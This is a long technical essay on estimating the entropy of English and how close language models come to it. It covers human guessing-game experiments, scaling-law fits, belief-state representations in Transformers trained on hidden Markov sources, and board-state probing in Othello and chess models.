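$$\log_2 27 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

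Cover and King's entropy estimate is the average negative logarithm of the fraction of their money that subjects bet on the correct character. Pretraining uses the same loss to score language models. A subject with a loss of 1.3 bits per character would turn one dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 characters.

Twelve subjects bet on a passage from the Jefferson biography, and their bets gave entropy estimates from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Pooling the bets gave an estimate of 1.25, according to Debowski (2018).

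All these experiments were small, and Shannon's only subject was apparently his wife. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) repeated the guessing game online with 683 people, who predicted 172,954 characters from *Wall Street Journal* sentences. They found that samples as small as Shannon's tend to give estimates that are too low, because they may contain no rare surprises. Using the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context, they estimated the entropy rate at 1.22 bits per character. Choosing the best sessions afterwards may favour people who happened to get easy sentences, and the researchers couldn't stop anyone from looking up the text.

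### Why a loss is only an upper bound

A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a KL divergence that is never negative, and experiments measure only the sum. If a model has a loss of 0.9 bits per character, the floor might be 0.85, which would make the model nearly perfect, or 0.4, which would make more than half of the loss excess. A later model with a loss of 0.7 would rule out the first possibility, but no model's loss can show that the floor is close below it.

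In 1992 a trigram model gave an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character on the entropy of English. By 2019 a neural network called Transformer-XL had reached 1.08 on text from Wikipedia. The texts were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement surely came from better models rather than from English becoming more predictable. Because these estimates depend on the quality of the model, Ren and colleagues went back to human subjects. Human predictions also give only an upper bound, since people aren't perfect predictors.

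### Longer contexts

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026, *Large language models and the entropy of English*) used language models to extend Shannon's experiment from 100 characters of context to about 10,000. They tested three publicly available models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on far less data. For each position in a long text, they measured the model's log loss, which they call the code length, and converted it from tokens to characters.

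On web pages, the losses were within Shannon's limits at 100 characters and kept falling slowly out to the longest contexts tested, with no sign of levelling off. The loss on Wikipedia articles also kept falling. The loss on poems was higher and seemed to reach a plateau. So English may have no single floor. A perfect predictor would have a different average loss on each kind of text, and on some kinds it would keep improving over thousands of characters.

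The decline can't just be an artefact of the models, because Scheibner and colleagues found long-range dependence in the text itself. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance apart, and measured a small statistical relationship between characters thousands of positions apart.

Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters. They could all have been near the floor, but they could equally share the same failings, since they are all Transformers trained largely on web text.

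Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with its uncertainty, the entropy of its predicted probabilities. A perfect predictor's average loss would equal its average uncertainty. At long contexts, the two were close for three of the models, while Qwen3's uncertainty was consistently lower than its loss. But they can also match in a model that is far from perfect. For example, a model that gives equal probability to Winograd's councilmen and demonstrators has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit.

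As their own model trained, its loss at short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. The model was still learning to use distant text after it had learned most of what it could from nearby characters. If larger models learn in the same order, some of their remaining excess loss probably comes from long-range structure they haven't yet learned.

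Test text that was also in the training data creates another problem. A model's loss on a memorized passage can be almost zero, well below the passage's entropy under the source, so the measured loss is no longer an upper bound on the entropy floor. If a model had memorized 5 per cent of a test set and had a loss of 1 bit per character on the rest, its measured loss would be about 0.95 bits per character.

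Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between genres might partly reflect how much of each genre the models had seen. They trained their own model on a filtered subset of C4, the web collection from which they also took test passages. Dated news articles allow a cleaner test, since an article published after December 2023, for example, cannot have been in the pretraining data of Llama 3.2 or OLMo 2.

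### From nats per token to bits per character

Most papers on language models report loss in nats per token, while Shannon worked in bits per character. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured the loss of Llama-3.3-70B on 925 short stories from the online forum Reddit. They plotted the total loss of each story against its length and fitted a line, whose slope was 2.56 nats per token. Converting this takes two steps:

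1. One nat is 1/ln 2, or 1.443 bits, so 2.56 nats per token is 3.69 bits per token.
2. Zhong and colleagues assume three to four characters per token. Dividing 3.69 by 4 gives 0.92 bits per character, and dividing it by 3 gives 1.23.

The estimate in bits per character therefore depends heavily on the number of characters assumed per token. Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.03 characters per token for Llama 3.2 on a collection of narratives, which favours the lower figure. On web text they counted 4.79, so a loss of 2.56 nats per token there would be only 0.77 bits per character.

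Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the measured 2.56 nats per token without using a language model's predictions. They assumed that a text divides into a few chunks of meaning, that each chunk divides again until only single tokens remain, and that every way of dividing a chunk is equally likely. With up to four chunks at each level, these random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured value. Both values were lower for children's stories and higher for poetry.

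The match is intriguing but doesn't establish where the floor is. The theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, all of which affect what comes next. Zhong and colleagues warn that 2.56 is one model's loss rather than a direct measurement of the entropy.

### Whether the entropy falls to zero

Shannon's entropy estimates seemed to level off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed them and proposed that the entropy of the next character keeps falling in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of preceding characters. A value of 1.3 bits at 100 characters would then fall to 0.13 bits at 10,000 and 0.013 at a million, and the entropy rate, which is the limit as *n* grows, would be zero.

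*Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) explains that if the entropy rate were zero, somebody who knew the infinite past would know the next character for certain. A finite text would still contain information. Adding up Hilberg's values gives about 26√*n* bits for the first *n* characters, so a novel of a million characters would contain about 26,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, compared with about 150 kilobytes at Ren and colleagues' 1.22 bits per character.

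Researchers now generally consider the original conjecture too strong, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The relaxed version keeps a positive rate *h* and proposes that the entropy approaches it as a power of the context length:

$$F_n \;\approx\; A\,n^{\beta-1} + h, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Ren and colleagues fitted this formula to all their data up to 70 characters and found a β of 0.48, close to Hilberg's one half, and an *h* of 1.39 bits. But a curve with *h* set to zero also fitted reasonably well, so they could not rule out Hilberg's original claim.

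The newer results for long contexts also don't settle whether text has an entropy rate of zero. Scheibner and colleagues note that the continued decline on web text is consistent with a rate of zero, but is much slower than the trend at short contexts would suggest. They also estimate that, for the kinds of text without a plateau, any floor must be below half a bit per character. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) studies artificial random sources with an entropy rate of zero, and describes the idea that English might be such a source as outside the mainstream.

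If the entropy rate of text is zero, nearly all of a model's loss on a long enough text is above the entropy floor, even if the model looks good by current standards. At the context lengths models use, the floor would still be above zero, but it might be far below any loss measured so far.

### The constant in scaling laws

Developers often train a series of small models so that they can forecast the loss of a large one. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

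$$L(N,D) \;=\; E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, leaving *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted *E* as the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) recounts. If they were right, subtracting *E* from a model's loss on the same kind of text would give its distance from the floor.

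In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. They estimated *E* at 1.817 nats per token, compared with the original 1.693. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the paper's fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up.

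The difference looks small on its own, but not relative to the gap being measured. The table applies both formulas to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues later trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Nats per token | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted distance from the floor | 0.227 | 0.157 |

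The estimated distance shrinks by nearly a third, although both fits use the same formula and largely the same experiments. Changing the formula can move the estimated floor much further. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might have losses of 2.7, 2.4 and 2.2. The three formulas in the next table all match these losses to two decimal places, where *n* is the number of tenfold increases in size (0, 1 and 2 for the three models).

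| Formula | Predicted loss after one more tenfold increase | Predicted loss after four more | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 + 0.9 × (2/3)ⁿ | 2.07 | 1.88 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 + 6/(4 + *n*) | 2.06 | 1.80 | 1.2 |
| 3.61/(2.38 + *n*)^0.336 | 2.05 | 1.77 | 0 |

The first formula is a power law plus a constant, like Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but with only one variable. Training a fourth model would barely distinguish the three formulas, yet their floors range from zero to 1.8. Even if the first formula were known to be right, its estimated floor would be sensitive to small changes in the losses. The floor would be 1.65 if the middle loss were 2.41 instead of 2.40, and 1.90 if it were 2.39.

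Real fits have the same weakness. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extrapolated to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei also point out that OpenAI's earlier formula (Kaplan et al., 2020) has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls toward zero, as Hilberg's conjecture would allow.

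Some evidence supports including a constant term. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without one. The exponents of the two fits differed by almost a factor of two, and their average squared errors differed by nearly a factor of ten. But all six models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the constant includes any loss that more data would have removed.

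Other recent work has found the constant hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), estimates of it varied widely between samples of 128 training runs each. In *Skaling* (2026), removing the constant from the fitting procedure and calculating it afterwards reduced the error of long extrapolations on one dataset from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues mathematically that the constant and the exponent amount to a single adjustable quantity, so a fitted floor isn't a measurement of the floor.

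Even a precise value of *E* might not equal the entropy of text, because it would be the limit for one kind of network, trained in one way and with a limited context length. A different design might reach a lower loss.

Extrapolation can even produce impossible entropy estimates. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compared the entropy of essays by 18 models with that of human text. The comparison is reasonable because text from a perfect predictor would have the same entropy as human text, but the paper used contexts of at most six symbols and extrapolated from there. It estimated the entropy of written English at 0.72 bits per word, whereas Ren and colleagues' figure implies six or seven, and its estimates for some of the models were negative.

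### Models and people

Although the floor is uncertain, models can still be compared with human readers.

| Estimate | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | One person | Biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Committee of bettors | Biography | 1.25 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | Best sessions among 683 people | Newspaper | 1.22 |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | Model | Wikipedia | 1.08 |
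| Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.3-70B | Short stories | 0.92 to 1.23 |

The average English word has 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so Ren and colleagues' 1.22 bits per character is about 6.7 bits per word. That is equivalent to giving the right next word a probability of about 1 in 105. For Transformer-XL, the figures are about 5.9 bits per word and 1 in 61.

Ren and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to outperform models at this game, but they listed reasons for caution. Transformer-XL had at least several hundred characters of context, while the human estimate came from contexts of up to 70 characters. The model's exact probabilities also give a tighter bound than a person's guess counts. No experiment in the table tested people and models on the same passages under the same conditions. Models probably predict ordinary text better than people do. If so,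 the entropy floor is below human performance, but we can't tell from this how far below.

### Which losses developers publish

The leading commercial developers don't appear to have published pretraining losses for their 2025 and 2026 models. These losses would be hard to compare anyway, because each developer uses its own training data and divides text into tokens in its own way. Researchers still publish losses from series of smaller training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei's four datasets included one for Llama 3, released in 2024, and one from a 2026 paper. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's loss on a text of their choice, as Scheibner and colleagues did. Outsiders usually can't do this for closed models, so the public can't tell how much closer to the floor the most capable models have come.

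### What a small gap can hide

If the re-fitted formula is right, Chinchilla is 0.157 nats, or 0.226 bits, per token above the floor, and the constant accounts for 92 per cent of its loss. That gap is an average, so the model could match the true probabilities on almost every token and lose an extra 10 bits on one token in 44, which is about 15 tokens on a 500-word page. If those were the tokens that depended on following an argument or doing a calculation, the model would be far from the floor where understanding matters, despite its small average gap.

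A language model could be within 0.01 bits per token of the entropy floor and still fail completely to predict Yudkowsky's 300-digit primes. Each failure adds nearly 1,000 bits of loss, so a gap of that size allows one failure in every 100,000 tokens, and products of such primes surely appear far less often than that in ordinary text.

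## Hidden Markov sources, where the perfect predictor can be calculated

A researcher can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would do on an artificial source, but not on English. A small network can also get close to zero excess loss on an artificial source and be tested on sequences from the same source it was trained on. This mostly resolves the questions of closeness and coverage, so researchers can focus on the mechanism step.

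### Updating a belief state

Many of these experiments use hidden Markov models, which have a set of states. At each step, the model emits a token and then either stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Suppose someone out of sight has two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 3/4, and coin B with probability 1/4. After each toss, she swaps coins with probability 1/10. She calls out the results but never says which coin she is holding, so the results are the tokens and the coin is the hidden state. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Before the first toss, it is 0.5 for each coin.

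If the first result is heads, the update has two parts:

1. Coin A would produce heads with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and coin B with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing 0.375 by their sum gives a probability of 0.75 that she tossed coin A.
2. She may since have swapped. The probability that she now holds coin A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The next toss will therefore land heads with probability 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. The table continues the calculation for two more tosses.

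| Results so far | Probability that she last tossed A | Probability that she now holds A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Heads, heads | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.571 | 0.557 | 0.529 |

A single formula covers both parts for any hidden Markov model. Let *b*(*i*) be the current probability of state *i*, and let *T*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>(*x*)</sup> be the probability that a source in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After token *x*, the new belief is

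$$b'(j) \;=\; \frac{\sum_i b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

The order of the tosses matters, so counting heads would not be enough. Tails, heads, heads contains the same results as the last row of the table, but it gives a probability of 0.614 for heads on the next toss, because the tails came earlier and she has had more chances to swap coins since. With these coins, the probability of heads is always 0.25 plus half the probability that the next toss uses coin A, so anyone who saw a perfect predictor's output could work out the belief state.

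In other sources, two different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10" they are also equally likely, because the observer can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. But if the next token is 0 in both cases, "010" must continue with 0 and "100" must continue with 1. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same state would lose the information it needs to predict the token after next.

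### Belief states in a trained network

Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark about understanding the underlying reality and describe it as a natural intuition that nobody had made formal. In their formal version, a good predictor must learn both the source's rules and how to infer its hidden state from the tokens. To test this, they trained a small Transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, Mess3 stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. After one A, the probability that the source is in A's state is 0.85, and after two it is about 0.975.

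A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal that contains nested copies of itself.

The network had four layers and represented each position in the text with 64 numbers. It was trained only on the letters. After training, Shai and colleagues used linear regression, a kind of linear probe, to predict the three probabilities from the final layer's activations. They found that the activations, when projected onto a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space, formed nearly the same fractal.

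A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which ruled out the network's design and starting parameters as the cause. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data still recovered the pattern in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the input sequences, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved as the network's loss approached the entropy floor.

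However, the fractal doesn't establish that a network represents belief states rather than just next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for Mess3, the two determine each other through a linear map. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish which one a network represents, and any network that predicts the next letter well has to produce those probabilities.

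Shai and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem. Its source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The source has five hidden states but 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer of the network represented the belief states well, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between belief states in the activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. So a network trained only on next-token prediction had distinguished belief states that give the same next-token probabilities.

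Training tends to find this linear representation of the belief states, but perfect prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a Transformer with parameters set by hand that solved the three-bit task perfectly, though its activations did not represent the belief states linearly. To predict perfectly, a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed list of numbers, provably has to retain everything in the past that matters for the future. A Transformer can look at all the earlier tokens again at every step, so the proof doesn't apply directly, and Shai and colleagues treat their claim about Transformers as a hypothesis. The 2024 experiments also didn't include interventions, so they couldn't show that the network used the representation the regression found.

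### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before it. A Transformer's attention step instead combines information from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a Transformer with a single attention layer could do under this restriction. The attention step can start from the belief before any tokens and add, for each earlier token, the change that this token would cause if it were the only one observed:

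$$\Pr(S) \;+\; \sum_{s}\big[\Pr(S\mid z_s)-\Pr(S)\big]$$

Here *S* is the current hidden state and *z<sub>s</sub>* is the token at position *s*. In the two-coin example, heads on the latest toss adds 0.25 × 0.8 to the probability of coin A, heads on the toss before adds 0.25 × 0.8², and so on, while tails subtracts the same amounts. After two heads the estimate is 0.86, while the exact probability is 0.80. After four heads the estimate is 1.09, which can't be a probability, and the exact value is 0.85. The sum is wrong because it counts each result as if the others hadn't already made coin A more likely.

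Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of sum in Transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Attention to a token depended almost entirely on how far back it was. Each step back multiplied the attention weight by 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states, so the factor was 0.55 when *x* was 0.15. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal close to the one the formula predicts but different from the true one. The next component, which processes each position separately, then warped this fractal into approximately the true one.

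The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention head (one set of weights) would do worse when *x* is above 1/3. The source then usually leaves its current state, so a token is evidence against that state one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head can't add some tokens' contributions and subtract others'. Networks with one head did predict worse on these sources. With two heads, one handled the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, as the theory predicted. The theory matched the networks best when the letters were moderately informative about the states, and the match gradually worsened outside that range.

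This is unusually detailed support for the mechanism step. The network computes something like the belief state, but it does so by adding up separate pieces of evidence and then correcting the total.

### Sources with several parts

If ten people each toss their own pair of coins and an observer sees all their results, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of hidden states. Storing a probability for every combination takes 1,023 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. But if the people act independently, the observer can keep one probability for each person, or ten numbers, without losing any information.

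*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these a network learns. The experiment ran five independent sources side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in total, so the tokens themselves did not show that there were five sources. Tracking every combination takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the sources separately takes 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, and each source had its own nearly separate subspace. A larger network with room for all 242 dimensions behaved similarly.

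They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can no longer track the parts separately without losing accuracy, because each token is evidence about all five parts if it is genuine and about none if it is random. Even so, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions. When the noise was heavier, the networks used more dimensions later in training and recovered the lost accuracy. Networks may therefore pass through a simplified picture of the source, in which related parts are treated as separate, on their way to perfect prediction.

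*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sources that react to one another's outputs. The paper calls these sources agents, though each is a simple random process without goals. With five agents, tracking every combination of their states would take 59,048 dimensions and tracking each agent separately would take 40. The networks' activations closely followed the 40-dimensional pattern. In a test with two agents, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent's state with the corresponding part from another sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one that the new belief implied. Similar interventions did not work well on some other sources.

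### Hidden Markov data in a prompt

The networks described so far were small and trained on the source itself. Large language models can also predict hidden Markov sequences that they encounter only in a prompt, where they have to work out both the source's rules and its current state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that the models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum.

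Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open-weight language models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They prompted each with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in training data. The language models' predictions improved for 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the language model and source, while probes fitted to shuffled beliefs did very badly. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about beliefs than the next-token probabilities could provide. When they changed the activations to represent a different belief state, the language models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting an arbitrary belief did not move the predictions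 towards that target.

There are several reasons for caution. The sources were chosen from those the models could predict well. Some of the probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, or on no earlier letter. The effect of the interventions could come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next-token probabilities, so it is unresolved whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

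A predictor that used only the most recent letters could also do well. With the two coins, a result from ten tosses ago shifts the belief by less than 0.03 on its own, so ignoring it reduces accuracy very little. For Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate predictions in a typical case only matched those of a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm consistently matched the language models. They also trained a one-layer Transformer on one source, and it learned to predict from a weighted combination of the last few tokens, almost identically to the best predictor of that type.

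This overlaps with Piotrowski and colleagues' account, in which attention also adds up weighted contributions from recent tokens. They describe the sum as a partial belief update, while the other account describes it as a statistical rule about recent letters. Both methods can predict almost perfectly on a source where older tokens quickly lose their influence on the next one, so low loss can't show that a network has tracked the hidden state exactly. Dai and colleagues also found information in the language models' earlier layers that later layers bypassed, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

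### From artificial sources to text

In principle, the theory covers any text, because a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any distribution over token sequences. But we can infer very little from this about what a language model must contain, because infinitely many different hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and nobody knows the states of one that produces English.

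Size is another obstacle. A source with only 20 yes-or-no hidden facts has about a million possible hidden states, while Qwen3.5-9B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that realistic board games have this problem. A board position determines how play can continue, so it acts as the belief state, which may be why probes can read board positions from models trained on game moves. But there are far too many positions for a network to give each its own dimension, so the network has to compress them.

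A predictor could compress its beliefs by tracking the parts of the world separately, but it may not be able to do this from text without losing information. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one of two interacting agents' tokens from the network, the belief a perfect predictor needed grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The parts were still separate in the source, but an observer could no longer track them separately using only the remaining tokens. Text similarly omits most of what its writers see and do.

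In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. He used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and found 13 candidate groups of features that formed a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If a group represents a belief, position within the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

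An intervention agreed with this evidence for only one group, which seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person, although the corner for the second person was hard to identify even in unaltered text. Pushing the activations towards a chosen corner produced matching text with a score of 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best random group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Researchers could check every point in the Mess3 fractal against an exact calculation, but ordinary text has no known set of hidden states to check against.

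## Othello and chess models that track the board

Unlike the state behind ordinary text, the position in a board game can be calculated from the moves so far, and it determines which moves are legal. Experiments on Othello and chess have used this to check whether a network that sees only moves learns to represent the board. They are the best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce world models.

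### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Letters label the rows from top to bottom, and numbers label the columns. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black, who goes first, plays C5, the disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, and playing C6 would turn the disc on D5 white again. A list of moves doesn't include the colours of the discs, so finding the legal moves from the list requires working out the captures.

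Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the training data described a board, colours or rules. Because the moves were random, a perfect predictor would divide its probability equally among the legal moves. Its loss would be 2 bits on the opening move, which has four options, and 1.58 bits on White's reply to C5, which has three.

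On games it had not seen, the move that Othello-GPT ranked highest was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that the network hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then looked for the board in the activations. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, while probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On a baseline copy of Othello-GPT with random parameters, the neural network probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, hardly better than linear probes on the same copy.

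To test whether the network used this representation, they edited it. Suppose Black opens with C5 and a researcher changes the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white instead of black. No real game can reach this board, because Black's first move always captures a disc. On the edited board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. A network that used the representation would change its predictions to match these moves.

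Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such edits to positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 to positions that it couldn't. For each edited board with n legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top n predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with about 2.6 when they left the activations alone. Editing one layer was not enough because the next layer partly undid the change, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

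### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using different labels. They classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for probes that classified discs as black or white.

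Linear probes for black and white discs failed because the turn passes to the other player after nearly every move. Suppose one direction in the activations has a value of +1 when a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe for black has to give that value the same weight on every turn, so it is right on only half the turns. A nonlinear probe can combine the value with whose turn it is, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded. They had concluded that the representation was nonlinear, but it was linear in whether a disc was "mine" or "yours", which they hadn't probed for.

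The linear code also made it much simpler to edit the model's internal board. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations flipped the disc there, with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

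### Chess, and the skill of the players

Random Othello games are unlike human text because no player is trying to win. Edits to the board representation had also worked poorly on a network trained on only about 130,000 human Othello games. Karvonen (2024) suspected that this was too few games, so in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* he trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The games were written in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as one token. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already recommended chess for testing how well language models track state, partly because its notation lets researchers query a model about the board with a simple prompt.

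The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It scored 64 per cent, counting draws as half a win, against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300 on the Elo scale used to rank players. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games matched a game in the training data. Linear probes classified the contents of each square as one of 13 possibilities with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for a network with random parameters.

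Karvonen's board edit removed a piece that the network was about to move. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the network's moves would have been legal with that piece missing, mostly because it kept moving the piece. The edit raised this to 92 per cent. It was less precise than the edits on Othello-GPT, and in one example it blurred the positions of other pawns.

Strong and weak human players often choose different moves in the same chess position, so a good predictor should estimate the players' skill as well as track the board. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

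He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". Adding it to the activations should make the network play as if the players were stronger. He tested this from the normal starting position and from positions reached after 20 random moves.

| Start of the game | Score with no edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
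|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are the scores of the larger network over 5,000 games in each condition. Stockfish had less computation per move than in the earlier test. The unedited network played much worse after random moves. Karvonen suggests that it was predicting the moves of weak players, since only weak players would have reached such positions. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of those games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

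The result resembles Andreas's encyclopedia, in which the network inferred the type of author and wrote accordingly. It also supports janus's view that a poor answer may reflect the character implied by the prompt. However, the skill vector might improve the choice of moves directly, without changing any estimate of who is playing. Adding the vector made little difference in games from the normal starting position. This gives only weak support to Sutskever's idea of extrapolating to a person of greater ability, but the training games had an average rating of 1,690, above the network's own level, so the network had little hidden ability to bring out.

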